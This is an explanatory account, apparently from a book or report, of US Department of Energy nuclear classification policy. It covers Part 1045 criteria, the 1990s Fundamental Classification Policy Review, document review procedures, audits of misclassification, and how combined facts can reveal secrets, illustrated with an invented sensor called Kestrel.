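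Another decision in 1971 covered only the Commission's current practice, disclosing that it did not "now" trap krypton or xenon, two gases produced in its production reactors. DOE did not declassify until 1994 whether the Commission had trapped any before March 1971 at two plants at the Savannah River Site, which made nuclear materials for weapons. The entry doesn't explain why, but other entries group releases of these gases with figures on plutonium production, so information about earlier trapping may have mattered to someone trying to estimate past output.

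Sometimes the negative statement is mainly what officials want to release. In 1998 DOE declassified three facts about its work on a pure fusion weapon, which would need no fission explosion. DOE had invested substantially in the idea, the investment had produced no credible design, and the United States neither had such a weapon nor was developing one. An outsider learns that one well-funded effort failed, but not which approaches DOE tried or whether every approach would fail.

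### Facts that are themselves secret

For some subjects, even the bare fact is secret. Many RDD-7 entries begin with "the fact that", which is evidence that officials once protected these facts, even though some now look obvious.

Military deployments are the clearest cases. According to the Federation's list, DOE declassified in 2011 the fact that the United States deploys the B61 nuclear bomb to NATO, in 2015 the past presence of US nuclear weapons in Okinawa, and in 2016 the fact that any retired weapon was at a former storage location in the United States. These facts would not help an engineer build a weapon, but they could have mattered to a military planner or a foreign government.

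Arvin Quist's *Subjective and Objective Secrets* bases its explanation on a distinction that the physicist Louis Ridenour drew in 1945. Operational secrets, such as the time and place of an invasion, are choices. They fit into a few words, almost anyone can understand them, and an adversary cannot discover them by experiment. Revealing a more general version of such a secret may be just as damaging, since an adversary who learns only that an invasion is coming has still been warned.

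Scientific secrets usually take long reports to explain, and another country can discover them independently. Ridenour told a Senate committee in 1946 that keeping such a secret only forces others to find the answer for themselves. A government can therefore describe a technical process in general terms and still leave a competitor with years of work, which is why the levels of detail work better for science and engineering than for military plans.

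But even in technical subjects, a bare fact can remove the greatest uncertainty. In *Declassifying Classified Information*, Quist calls the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 the first major declassification of US atomic energy information. The explosion revealed that a fission bomb was possible, so deciding to use the weapon meant disclosing that fact, even without an official statement. Quist points out that once other countries know something can be done, they can work toward it with confidence.

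The people who prepared the Smyth Report, the official account of the wartime project, allowed for this effect five days later. One of their tests for releasing an item asked whether competent scientists already knew it, or could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge "combined with the knowledge that the project was in the overall successful". An outsider who knew that the project had succeeded could infer other facts more easily, by ruling out explanations under which it would have failed.

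A general statement can help a rival more than a specific one, so generality does not guarantee safety. A rival choosing among ten production methods may spend years on the wrong ones. A sentence identifying the method that works could save those years even if it contains no numbers, whereas the precise temperature of one step might save only a few weeks of tests.

The advantage has limits. General Leslie Groves told Congress in October 1945 that the project had solved "hundreds and hundreds of problems", that there were probably several ways to solve many of them, and that another country would need money, labor and time to do the same. Hiroshima showed that a bomb could be built, but a rival would still have to find solutions to those problems. A fact about a particular method helps a rival more than a fact about feasibility, because the rival then knows where to begin.

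Guides deal with the problem by classifying some bare facts. Until 2001 the sentence about mandrels was classified, although it gives no dimensions or instructions. This is consistent with the entailment rule, which requires a specific statement to be at least as secret as the general statements that follow from it, but doesn't require the general ones to be unclassified.

A bare fact is hard to protect, however, because so many other statements entail it. If the existence of a method is secret, so is every report that describes the method, and perhaps a good deal of ordinary research that points toward it. The Commission faced this problem in 1950 with implosion, one way of setting off a fission weapon. It decided that otherwise releasable work should not stay classified solely because it might hint at the idea of implosion. Authors still could not refer to the idea directly, and the details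 remained highly classified. To keep secrecy from spreading through unrelated science, the Commission had accepted that readers might infer the bare fact.

In 1967 the Commission tried a different arrangement for new methods of separating isotopes. Research on any method other than gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge was unclassified as long as the Commission was satisfied that the method had no reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of special nuclear material. Once a method had that potential, all further work on it became Secret Restricted Data until the Commission specifically released it. Scientists could therefore explore speculative ideas openly. But a competitor who knew the policy and saw a promising line of papers stop would have a clue that the method looked likely to work, which was the fact the Commission was trying to protect.

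## How officials decide where the line falls

A topic states a decision and usually leaves out the reasoning. Section 1045.70 of Part 1045 sets out what the Director of the Office of Classification at the Department of Energy (DOE) must consider when deciding whether new information is Restricted Data (RD).

### The test for new information

To be classified, information must fall within the broad definition of Restricted Data (RD), and its release must be reasonably expected to cause undue risk. Under the eCFR text, the Director must check that no prohibition applies, consider the Department of Energy's presumptions for certain subjects, and weigh seven criteria.

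The prohibitions are in section 1045.75. Nobody may classify information as RD, keep it classified or block its declassification in order to:

- conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or an administrative error;
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency;
- restrain competition;
- hold back information that needs no protection for national security or nonproliferation reasons;
- restrict circulation unduly by choosing an improper level;
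- hold back information that bears solely on the physical environment or on public or worker health and safety.

Most of these concern motives. A report that embarrasses a laboratory can still be classified if it also reveals a weapon's vulnerability, and an outsider who cannot read the report cannot easily check the reason. The word "solely" in the last item also allows some secrecy. The Department of Energy's *Openness Press Conference Fact Sheets* (1997) describe old records from the plutonium production site at Hanford, many of which seemed unrelated to national security. Officials had classified many of them because readers could have used them to estimate how much plutonium the site produced. After the department declassified the amount, it could release the records.

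If no prohibition applies, the Director evaluates these criteria:

1. whether the information is so widely known, or so apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would cast doubt on the credibility of the system;
2. whether publication would help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise jeopardize a US weapon;
3. whether it would hinder nonproliferation by significantly helping potential adversaries with nuclear weapons, the materials for them or other military uses of nuclear energy;
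4. whether it would help terrorists make a nuclear weapon, produce nuclear materials or use special nuclear material in an attack;
5. whether it would harm US foreign relations;
6. whether it would benefit public welfare, including public discussion, education and economic growth;
7. whether it would benefit a government program by reducing costs or improving public acceptance.

The last two criteria cover the benefits of publication. Part 1045 has no weights for the criteria, no score that makes information secret, and no rule for how a benefit offsets a risk. An "undue" risk most naturally means one that is too large for what publication would achieve, so the Director could accept a small risk for a large benefit but not for a trivial one.

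Some of the Department of Energy's published reasons for declassifying information resemble the criteria. One reason given in its *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001) is that private firms were already advertising their expertise in the subject on the internet. Another is that declassification would allow historical photographs and videotapes to go back on display.

### Significant doubt

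The Director cannot classify new information if there is significant doubt about the need, so whoever wants it classified must justify the secrecy. An official who thinks a fact might help an adversary, but cannot explain how, should not be able to get it classified.

If a reviewer finds no guidance and refers the question to the Director, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret until there is an answer. The Director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information. If it doesn't, the Director must make an initial determination and report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. DOE then adds the decision to its guides as appropriate, possibly as a new topic.

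The clause also applies only to initial determinations. Officials evaluate the same seven criteria when they consider declassifying existing RD, but the clause as worded does not forbid them to keep it classified when the case is doubtful. A fact that DOE classified decades ago may therefore stay secret even if the evidence would be too weak to classify it today.

### Defining the information first

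Quist (1993), in *Security Classification of Information*, arranged the decision as a sequence of questions. He was then a classification officer at Oak Ridge, and his order is useful because an official can often stop before reaching the hardest question:

1. What precisely is the information?
2. Why, precisely, should it be classified?
3. Does the government have the power to control it?
4. Do adversaries already know it, or can they readily obtain it?
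5. How do the risks of disclosure compare with the benefits?

Only after this does the official choose a level and decide how long the secrecy should last.

Suppose someone proposes to classify "the coolant" in the Kestrel, an invented sensor. The proposal is too vague for the official to justify. The coolant's name might help an adversary copy the sensor, but knowing that the sensor has a coolant would help very little. Warehouse crews may need to know that the liquid is flammable. Each statement has its own risks and benefits, so the official treats the coolant's name, existence and flammability as separate topics and classifies only the name. If only one plausible coolant were flammable, the warning would reveal the name, and the official would have to weigh the two together.

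Quist describes real decisions just as narrowly. His *Declassifying Classified Information* counts the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as two declassifications. The first revealed that a fission bomb can be produced using enriched uranium, and the second revealed that one can be produced using plutonium.

What adversaries can readily obtain is harder to determine precisely, although the Manhattan Project tried. An item could pass part of the test for inclusion in the Smyth Report if a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. Applying even this definite standard requires guessing how the research would go. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) warns that estimates of time and resources can mislead, because methodical investigators may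 miss a technique despite spending heavily, while a clever adversary may find a cheap alternative.

Quist lists six criteria for risks and eight for benefits in the final comparison. Foreign relations are on both lists, whereas Part 1045 mentions only harm to them. *Responsible Openness*, a report by an advisory panel to the Secretary of Energy (Meserve, Albright and colleagues, 1997), gives a case for counting both the harm and the benefit to foreign relations. In 1994 DOE published the remaining secret dates and yields of US nuclear tests and called on Russia to do the same. Russia published its first account of Soviet tests in July 1996. But the panel notes that France and Britain, close allies, had concerns about parts of DOE's openness program.

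### How a decision can change

In 1945 the Tolman Committee expected the need for secrecy to change with experience, scientific progress and the international situation. Part 1045 now provides several occasions to reconsider a classification decision.

DOE must review its nuclear guides at least every five years, and it declassifies any information that no longer meets the criteria. Other agencies must check their own nuclear guides against DOE's current ones at least as often.

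Anyone may also propose that DOE declassify information. The proposal must be in writing and describe the information, but it need not include a reason. According to the eCFR text, the head of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security considers proposals "on an ongoing basis", with no deadline for an answer. Outsiders are at a disadvantage because they have to describe information they are not allowed to see.

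Under Part 1045, people with access to RD are "encouraged and expected" to challenge a classification they believe is wrong. The rule forbids retribution against employees who do so. They can dispute either a guide topic or the classification of a document. The agency has 60 days to give an initial response. If the response is unsatisfactory, or if none has come after 180 days, the employee can appeal to the Director of the Office of Classification. A further appeal goes to the head of the parent office, whose decision is final.

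An employee can also skip the agency and write directly to the Director. This may save time if the dispute is about the topic itself, because other agencies can only interpret existing guidance on RD and must forward any challenge to that guidance.

### The Fundamental Classification Policy Review

The largest test of these judgments came in the mid-1990s, when DOE reconsidered almost everything it kept secret. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had begun an Openness Initiative in December 1993, disclosing among other things that the government had concealed a fifth of US nuclear tests. In February 1995 DOE asked Albert Narath, a former president of Sandia National Laboratories, to lead the Fundamental Classification Policy Review, which it calls the first comprehensive review of nuclear weapons classification policy since the Tolman Committee's.

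Narath's group divided about 50 headquarters guides among seven working groups, with some deliberate overlap between their subjects. There were also about 800 local guides. The members needed security clearances because many arguments for or against a release were classified. Accounts of the group's size vary from about 50 experts to more than 80. Members of the public could comment in writing or at meetings in Washington and Oakland. In its notice *Office of Nonproliferation and National Security; Fundamental Classification Policy Review*, the Department of Energy (1996) announced a draft report and gave the public three weeks to respond.

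The final report, dated January 1997, gives no total for the topics examined, but the number must have been large. A single guide on naval propulsion had about 600 topics, though the group left that guide to a separate review already under way.

The group recommended declassification actions on 62 topics and stricter protection for 137. Its general conclusions show how the same criteria can lead to different results:

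| Subject | Recommendation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple presence of a material at a particular site | Open | Secrecy complicated waste disposal and reporting |
| The Army's discontinued reactor program | Open | Release was unlikely to reveal anything significant about naval reactors or current missions |
| Total stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium | Open | The surplus was so large that the totals no longer needed protection |
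| Total stock of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen | Keep secret for now | The stock was decaying, and a future shortage could weaken the US deterrent |
| Data from nuclear tests | Keep secret | The data could help others improve weapons and would be hard to obtain independently |

The recommendation about materials at sites is now one of the presumptions in Part 1045.

Narath's group also proposed, as a general principle, that classification rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security and no other reason". DOE's policy at the time was to balance four aims, including national defense and the peaceful use of atomic energy. Under the group's principle, the government would have to justify secrecy, and nobody would have to show that a release was useful. Officials applying Part 1045 still have to consider the benefits of a release. This can favor openness when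 a release carries some risk, but an official could also misuse this requirement by demanding a benefit before releasing something harmless.

However, the group advised officials to "err on the side of protection rather than disclosure" when judging how useful weapons information would be to adversaries. For new information, this advice is hard to reconcile with the rule on significant doubt. The conflict is smaller for information that is already classified, because that rule covers only initial determinations.

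DOE and the Department of Defense (DoD) agreed in December 1997 on what to do with the recommendations, which by then covered about 70 areas. The Department of Energy later counted 72 technical recommendations for declassification and reported their status at the end of 2000:

- 45 were fully in effect;
- 18 had approval, but DOE was still publishing the revised guides;
- 5 were still under review by several agencies;
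- 4 had been dropped.

Officials had therefore approved 63 of the 72. But three years after the agreement, a quarter of the total still lacked revised guides, and reviewers can't apply a decision routinely until the guides include the new topics.

The proposals for stricter protection changed more. The Department of Defense said that it and DOE set up a joint group to recommend safeguards for the most sensitive information based on threat, cost and operational impact. Narath's group had suggested Top Secret classification as one option. A second interagency review rejected that as too expensive for the security it would add, and instead recommended tighter limits on access to a small part of the information. DOE also raised some information from Confidential to Secret in December 2000.

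The group had less success changing the law. It asked Congress to end the "born classified" rule by limiting RD to data that the Secretary of Energy designates, and to let DoD protect Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) as ordinary national security information. RD is still born classified, and FRD still exists. The group also wanted broader authority to reclassify information, arguing that officials would be less timid about releasing it if they could correct a mistake.

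New declassifications fell sharply after the review, perhaps because few easy cases remained, though political attention had also moved on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy System to Undergo "Thoughtful Scrutiny"* (2016) credits the review with "notable success" and says it inspired the later government-wide reviews of classification guidance.

### An agency judging its own secrets

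Critics can object that these criteria are qualitative and that the agency holding the secrets applies them. "Significantly assisting" an adversary has no agreed measure, and Meserve and colleagues observe that different analysts will weigh the drawbacks and benefits of openness differently. The Department of Energy's published reasons don't always help an outsider follow its judgment. In its report for 2000, the department used the same sentence to justify three of the six declassifications it described: the information would not significantly assist another nuclear nation or a would-be proliferator.

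The Fundamental Classification Policy Review had the same weakness. In 1995 the National Academies recommended a board of outside experts to give it systematic advice. Meserve's panel examined the results but had neither the opportunity nor the expertise to recheck the technical conclusions, and Narath was one of its members. The panel noted in the review's favor that the experienced insiders who conducted it proposed sweeping changes, though they might have been expected to be cautious.

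DOE can reply that Part 1045 limits its discretion. The Director must not classify new information when there is significant doubt, employees can appeal, and anyone who misclassifies information knowingly, willfully or through negligence may face sanctions. DOE also made the original rule through public notice and comment, which Meserve's panel called a "radical departure" from issuing internal orders. DOE said at the time that it chose a regulation partly so that it could not easily abandon openness later.

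These are real constraints, especially when an employee who knows the subject is willing to use them. But the Director decides whether a doubt is significant and also hears the first appeal to DOE. The final appeal on RD stays within DOE too, so someone who thinks DOE consistently overestimates a risk can make the case several times, but only to DOE. For ordinary national security information, an interagency panel hears appeals.

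## How a reviewer applies a guide to a document

After the Department of Energy (DOE) puts its decisions into a guide, reviewers apply them to reports, slides, emails and drawings. *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* (Code of Federal Regulations, Part 1045, Subpart D) sets out the procedure for nuclear information. DOE's internal order *Identifying Classified Information* (2014) gives its staff and contractors more detailed instructions.

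### From draft to marked document

An engineer at a weapons laboratory may know the subject of her technical report better than anyone else, but that does not give her the authority to decide whether the report is classified. Until someone with that authority reviews it, she has to treat it as a working paper. She dates it, writes "Draft" or "Working Paper" on the cover, and marks the top and bottom of every page with the highest classification level and category that the report might contain. Anyone may apply these markings, since they are only a cautious guess.

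She can keep the draft in this state for 180 days after her last change. A derivative classifier must review it sooner if she sends it outside the group that produced it or files it permanently.

The classifier begins by checking his authority, which covers only certain subjects. Sinkula's handbook for Los Alamos tells classifiers to turn down a document they don't understand well enough, even if its subject is on their list. The classifier also looks for information that belongs to another agency or a foreign government, which may require a different guide. He then compares the document's statements with the guide's topics. This takes more than matching words, because the handbook tells him to consider how people use the information and what a reader could infer from it in context.

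The report as a whole gets the highest level and the highest category found in it. Restricted Data (RD) ranks above Formerly Restricted Data (FRD), which ranks above National Security Information (NSI). If one paragraph is Confidential RD and another is Secret NSI, the report is Secret RD, even though no single paragraph is. This protects every paragraph adequately, but someone who sees only the cover will think the nuclear content is more sensitive than it is.

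The front page of an RD document shows its level, a standard warning that it contains RD, and a block naming the classifier and the guide. The regulation gives the example "Derived From: CG-ABC-1, 10/16/2014, DOE OC", where "OC" is the Office of Classification. Anyone who doubts the decision can check it against the same edition of the guide.

The classifier must mark the level and category of the title, but Part 1045 doesn't require him to mark each paragraph of an RD document, and each agency sets its own policy on paragraph marking. Without these markings, a later reader cannot tell which parts are classified, and a reviewer who wants to release part of the report has to check it against the guide again. If the author wants most of the report to circulate widely, she should put the classified material in a separate addendum.

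If the classifier finds nothing classified or otherwise controlled, he tells the author that the report is unclassified. At Los Alamos he doesn't have to mark the report, and the handbook encourages but does not require him to keep a record of the review. If he missed a secret, there may therefore be little record of the mistake.

### Who may decide

A derivative classifier can do only some of the jobs in a review:

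| Task | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Mark an unreviewed draft as a working paper | Its author |
| Classify a document containing RD or FRD | A derivative classifier for that subject |
| Review a document that may contain RD for public release | The Director of the Office of Classification or a DOE official with delegated authority |
| Declassify a document marked RD | A person authorized by DOE |
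| Declassify a document marked FRD | A person authorized by DOE or the Department of Defense (DoD) |
| Decide whether RD that no guide covers is classified | The Director of the Office of Classification |

When a derivative classifier decides that a report is unclassified, the engineer can share it with colleagues but cannot yet publish it. Under the Department of Energy's order, the site's classification officer, or a derivative classifier with written permission to do this work, must review anything in a classified subject area that is intended for a public web page, a news organization or Congress.

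Removing the secrets from a document is also restricted. A derivative classifier may cut the RD out of a report to make a version for internal use, but not one for the public. The report must come from his own agency and have markings on each portion, and someone with the right authority must then check the result.

One person who knows the subject can classify a document, but declassifying a whole document generally takes two. The second must be a derivative declassifier, which is a separate appointment with its own training. This stricter rule guards against releases that DOE cannot undo, but it also means that removing unnecessary classification takes more work than applying it.

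Derivative classifiers at DOE headquarters take a two-day course, usually online and with about ten students, according to the Department of Energy's *Course Catalog* (2025). They have a week to complete the final examination and need at least 80 percent to pass. Within six months, they may also have to take a practical test on the guides they will use. Part 1045 requires further training every two years.

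The two-day course covers only procedure, and DOE expects students to know the weapons technology already. At Los Alamos, derivative classifiers are almost always senior, full-time employees with expertise in a physical science or engineering. DOE staff who need authority only to send email on classified systems can take a two-hour computer course instead.

### When no topic fits, or two do

A statement is not automatically unclassified just because the guide doesn't cover it. However, Sinkula's handbook lets classifiers clear some information without a matching topic in the guide. They may do so if the information has no technical or programmatic content, such as a line thanking the safety committee, or if it is identical to something the government has officially released as unclassified.

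If no current guidance exists, a DOE classifier may use an "unclassified" topic from a canceled guide to show that information is unclassified, but cannot use a "classified" topic from the same guide to classify anything. The difference is reasonable for RD because DOE cannot reclassify RD once it has properly declassified it, while an old decision to keep something secret may since have changed.

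If none of this settles the matter, the classifier is not allowed to decide and takes the question to the agency's Restricted Data management official, who may know of another guide. If that official finds nothing, the document goes to the Director of the Office of Classification. The Director has 30 days to find existing guidance, or a total of 90 days to make a new determination. During that time, the document stays protected as at least Secret. For FRD, DOE and DoD must make the new determination jointly.

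One sentence can therefore delay a report by three months. The author may prefer to delete the sentence, but that leaves the question open for the next person who writes about the subject.

Two topics can also assign different levels to the same information. Sinkula notes that the guidance may be ambiguous, outdated or truly contradictory. The classifier asks the classification office for help and uses the more restrictive topic in the meantime. Outdated guidance is hard to avoid entirely because DOE's order gives classification officers 60 days to pass new guidance to their classifiers, so two people could use different editions for weeks without breaking a rule. However, officers must send out any decision that raises a classification as soon as possible.

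These rules favor secrecy while a question is open. Personal incentives could push classifiers further in the same direction, since they would presumably fear more trouble for releasing a secret than for withholding a harmless fact. DOE partly addresses this by not penalizing reasonable readings of a guide, and Los Alamos treats excessive classification as an error too, including marking a Confidential document Secret.

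### A memo about Kestrel

The secrets of Kestrel, the invented heat sensor, are NSI, but suppose that its agency has adopted the same review procedure, including the deadlines. A test engineer writes a four-sentence memo, and a derivative classifier compares it with the Kestrel guide:

| Sentence | Topic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel detects heat. | 102, general principle of operation | Unclassified |
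| Its detection range is more than 10 km. | 103.1, range stated as "more than 10 km" | Unclassified |
| It has detected a target at 14.2 km. | 103.2, any narrower statement | Secret |
| It has a new supply contract. | None | Refer |

The third sentence is secret because it reveals Kestrel's range more precisely than the open statement does. A sensor that has detected a target at 14.2 km must have a range of at least 14.2 km. The sentence does not use the word "range", so a classifier who searched the memo for that word would have found only the harmless sentence.

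The fourth sentence mentions a supply contract, which is part of the program's business, so the classifier can't clear it as having no programmatic content. Some statements about the contract could be sensitive. For example, naming a supplier that made only one product might reveal Kestrel's coolant, which is Confidential under topic 104.2. The memo doesn't name the supplier, but the guide has no topic under which the existence of a contract is unclassified, so the classifier refers the question.

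The third sentence makes the memo Secret, whatever the answer about the fourth. The referral therefore doesn't affect how the engineer stores the memo, but it matters if someone requests a public version. In that case, two reviewers, including a derivative declassifier, bracket the parts to remove. Under DOE's order, they must bracket enough to stop a reader from reconstructing the secret, but leave unbracketed any unclassified information they can safely separate from it. In the third sentence, they need to remove only the distance.

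While the question about the contract is open, the draft of the redacted memo reads:

> Kestrel detects heat. Its detection range is more than 10 km. It has detected a target at [deleted]. [Awaiting a decision]

The agency can't release this version yet. Suppose that the Director decides that the existence of a supply contract is unclassified and the supplier's name is Confidential. The guide gains two subtopics, and the reviewers can finish the memo:

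> Kestrel detects heat. Its detection range is more than 10 km. It has detected a target at [deleted]. It has a new supply contract.

If the engineer had added that the test result was 4.2 km better than the published minimum of 10 km, the reviewers would have had to delete that as well, because a reader could add the two numbers to get the result.

Finally, someone removes the bracketed text from a copy, and another person compares the result with the bracketed version. Any topic numbers the reviewers wrote beside their deletions must also be removed. Under DOE's order, staff make an electronic copy by redacting the memo on paper and scanning it, which leaves no hidden text for a reader to recover.

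### A list of warning words

Many people who review old government records have no nuclear guide and no expertise in nuclear weapons. An archivist checking diplomatic cables for ordinary NSI may come across a sentence about a weapon. Congress addressed this problem in a 1998 law that requires agencies to check historical records page by page before declassifying them, unless a group of files is "highly unlikely" to contain RD or FRD. A later law extended the search to records that agencies had already declassified.

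In its 2026 booklet of RD and FRD indicators, the Department of Energy (DOE) tells these reviewers to send it three kinds of classified document: those that DOE or its predecessors originated, those marked RD or FRD, and those without such markings that use nuclear terms in a relevant context. In DOE's example, a reviewer should refer a document that uses the word "barrier" about uranium production, but not one that uses it about a fence. Reviewers who are unsure of the context should refer the document, and they don't need to know whether the information would be RD or FRD.

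Unlike a guide, which determines the classification, the booklet is designed to miss as little as possible. DOE would rather receive many harmless documents than miss one secret, so it does not penalize reviewers for referring too much and accepts the resulting delay to public release as necessary.

A similar list for Kestrel might include the sensor's name. A reviewer using it would refer the whole memo, and also a shorter memo containing only the first two sentences. A derivative classifier with the guide could clear the shorter memo in a minute. A list can also miss things. If the engineer had written "the new sensor picked up the aircraft at 14.2 km", a search for "Kestrel" would have found nothing.

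Reviewers therefore need to recognize the subject as well as the words. DOE's course for people who review historical records at other agencies lasts three or four days, longer than the one for derivative classifiers, because it must cover nuclear science, weapons and production. Passing the examination certifies these reviewers only to recognize possible RD and FRD and set it aside for DOE.

DOE explains in the booklet that the training helps people remember the terms and also shows them how difficult classification is, so that they do not attempt it themselves. According to DOE, many errors occur when a reviewer notices a listed word in the relevant context but wrongly decides that the passage is not sensitive. A better list would not prevent this mistake, because the reviewer has already noticed the right word.

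### Secrets in released records

In 1999 the Department of Energy (DOE) began searching declassified records at the National Archives for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, and it reported the results to Congress. It examined about 100 million pages for its third report. Later batches were much smaller, including those in DOE's *Eighth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* and *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007). DOE searched microfilm for the twenty-first report. The figures for the twenty-second report come from the Federation of American Scientists' *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*.

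| Report | Pages examined | Pages with RD or FRD | Rate per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | About 100 million | 840 | 8 |
| Eighth | About 1.5 million | 422 | 280 |
| Twenty-first | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Twenty-second | More than 465,000 | 736 | Almost 1,600 |
| Twenty-fifth | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 300 |

DOE issued the twenty-first and twenty-second reports within months of each other in 2006, but the rate in the twenty-second was more than 400 times as high. The likely reason is that some collections contain far more nuclear information than others, so none of these figures can serve as a general error rate. Reviewers can hardly have become that much worse within months, and other people had declassified the records years before.

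The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) describes the nine pages in the twenty-first report as a "vanishingly small error rate", arguably as low as an agency that manages risk could expect to achieve. DOE continued the search because, it said, old weapon designs are often simpler and would therefore be the most useful to a country building its first weapon. Counting pages does not settle the argument, because one page about a design could do more harm than hundreds about old storage sites. Of the 1,193 pages in the twenty-fifth report, 854 contained FRD, a category that includes storage locations and stockpile numbers.

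The documents in the eighth and twenty-fifth reports came from the State Department and parts of the military, not from DOE or its predecessors. The originating agencies or the National Archives had declassified them. Many had incorrect markings (151 of the 166 documents in the eighth report and 307 of the 515 in the twenty-fifth), which DOE believes may have contributed to their release. If a clerk left the RD warning off a letter in the 1950s, a reviewer in the 1990s could have mistaken it for an ordinary military secret old enough to release.

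These figures cover only secrets that got out, not harmless records that reviewers withheld or sent to DOE unnecessarily. A policy of referring every doubtful document must produce some of these.

### Audits of DOE's own classifiers

People who work with guides appear to make few serious errors. The best figures are in *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Department of Energy inspectors checked 12,170 documents in 34 inspections between 2000 and 2005 and found 20 misclassified, or 0.16 percent. They found no errors in 25 of the inspections.

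The error rate differed between sites. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia accounted for 1,032 of the documents and 10 of the errors, a rate of about 1 percent, compared with about 0.09 percent elsewhere. Laboratory reports probably contain more of the technical detail that makes classification difficult, though GAO did not test this explanation.

Most of the 20 documents were classified, but at the wrong level or in the wrong category. The more serious errors involved documents that people had treated as unclassified. At Los Alamos, inspectors found one such document in the technical library, containing classified information about nuclear weapons. At Sandia, they checked more than 170 unclassified documents and found two with classified information. GAO notes that such errors are unlikely to be discovered without systematic inspections.

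GAO had reservations about the method. DOE had no complete inventory of its classified documents, so its inspectors could not draw a random sample. At Los Alamos they chose documents freely from the vaults and libraries, but at another site they could choose only from documents that local officials had selected. GAO also lacked the expertise to check the inspectors' decisions.

Even a perfect sample would measure only how consistently people apply the guides. If a topic kept something secret for no good reason, inspectors would still count a classifier who followed it as correct. Inspectors can also misread a guide. They reported two errors at the Kansas City Plant, which makes weapon components, but the plant appealed and DOE agreed that the plant's classifiers were right.

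DOE accepted GAO's recommendation to choose documents more randomly. Its 2014 order requires classification officers to check a representative sample of classified documents every year, using standard statistical methods to set the sample size. They must also check a comparable number of unclassified documents on classified subjects, which gives them a chance to find secrets a reviewer missed.

A later audit shows how much the result depends on what counts as an error. For the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Followup Review of Controls Over the Department's Classification of National Security Information* (2017), inspectors examined 232 documents and emails containing NSI. They sorted the errors by seriousness and counted each document once, under its worst error:

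- none had a critical error, such as a classification that was too low;
- 17 had a major error, such as a classification that was too high or an incorrect declassification instruction;
- 153 had only marking errors, such as missing paragraph markings.

Only 62 of the 232 documents (27 percent) were free of errors, but the inspectors thought none of the errors was likely to release a secret. These results cannot be compared directly with GAO's because the inspectors chose the documents by judgment, excluded RD and FRD, and counted many errors in form. NSI also requires paragraph markings and declassification instructions, which create more opportunities for error.

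Other agencies have similar problems. The council of federal inspectors general (CIGIE, 2019) found that all 13 inspectors general who reviewed their agencies in 2013 reported discrepancies in derivative classification, as did 11 of 13 in 2016.

The DOE inspectors blamed inattention, weak enforcement by managers and a lack of practice among people who seldom classified anything. At one site, however, many of the marking errors came from a template that followed an incorrect example in DOE's marking guide.

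## When open facts combine, and when secrets are already public

A derivative classifier can check every sentence of a report against the guide, find each one unclassified, and still clear a report in which two sentences together reveal a secret. The classifier may also find a secret that the report's author copied from a newspaper. The Department of Energy (DOE) has rules for both situations.

### Association and compilation

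Section 1045.130 of the regulation (eCFR text) distinguishes two kinds of combination. An association is two or more different facts that produce a classified statement when combined "in a specific way". A compilation is a large number of pieces of information, often similar, whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value to make the whole set classified. Either can also raise the level of information that is already classified.

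| | Association | Compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Two or more different facts | Many items, often similar |
| What needs protection | The statement that the facts reveal together | The value of the set as a whole |
| Who may classify it as Restricted Data (RD) | A derivative classifier | A derivative classifier if a topic applies, otherwise the Director of the Office of Classification |
| Marking of portions | Each associated portion gets the level and category of the association | Never |

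In TCG-NAS-2, its guide for nuclear assembly systems, the Department of Energy is stricter about associations. A derivative classifier may classify an association only if a topic covers it, and the Director decides all other cases. This probably makes little practical difference, because an association reveals a specific statement and the guide often has a topic for it, whereas a compilation may be valuable for a reason that no topic describes.

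Part 1045 forbids marking the individual portions of a compilation without explaining why, but either marking would mislead. If every line of an inventory were marked Secret, a classifier who used it as a source would treat a single line as Secret, although it is open by itself. If every line were marked unclassified, someone could copy the lines into new documents until the whole list was circulating. The Department of Energy also requires each compilation to carry a notice that forbids its use as a source document.

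An association between facts can be classified even when each fact is harmless on its own. For example, two sentences may both be marked Confidential only because they appear in the same memo, and a classifier who later quotes just one of them could wrongly keep the marking.

### Two facts about a factory

Kestrel, the invented heat sensor, has a coolant whose name is Confidential under topic 104.2. Suppose that its agency has left two other facts open:

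- Site A builds only Kestrels.
- Site A buys only coolant X.

Under Topic 104.1, anyone may already say that Kestrel uses a coolant. A reader who combines the three facts will conclude that Kestrel uses coolant X. The conclusion could be wrong, for example if another site fills the sensors, but most readers would accept it. A memo that contains both sentences about Site A is therefore Confidential.

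Quist's *Classification of Associations of Information* (1993), a chapter of his book on classification, describes a similar case. If a contractor's only product is one classified subsystem, shipping a part to that contractor may reveal something secret about the subsystem. A plant that makes many products can order the same part openly, as long as nothing else connects the part to the secret use. Site A could likewise protect the coolant by making a second product that needed a different coolant.

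Classifying the memo does nothing about a reader who finds the two sentences in separate documents. The entailment rule for single statements extends to pairs. If A and B together entail C, and officials want to protect C, then:

max(level(A), level(B)) ≥ level(C)

At least one of the two facts has to be as secret as the conclusion, as the Los Alamos keystone principle also requires. The Kestrel agency should therefore classify one of the facts about Site A. It would probably choose the purchases, since the neighbors may already know what the factory makes.

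People's names can also reveal secrets by association. In Quist's chapter on associations, a report becomes classified if its distribution list includes the manager of a secret project, which reveals the project's interest in the subject. A consultant with a narrow specialty can reveal what a contract is about, and an expert's visit can reveal what a laboratory is working on. For this reason, experts on the Manhattan Project often traveled under assumed names. One document came out under another person's name because its real author's name would have made it classified.

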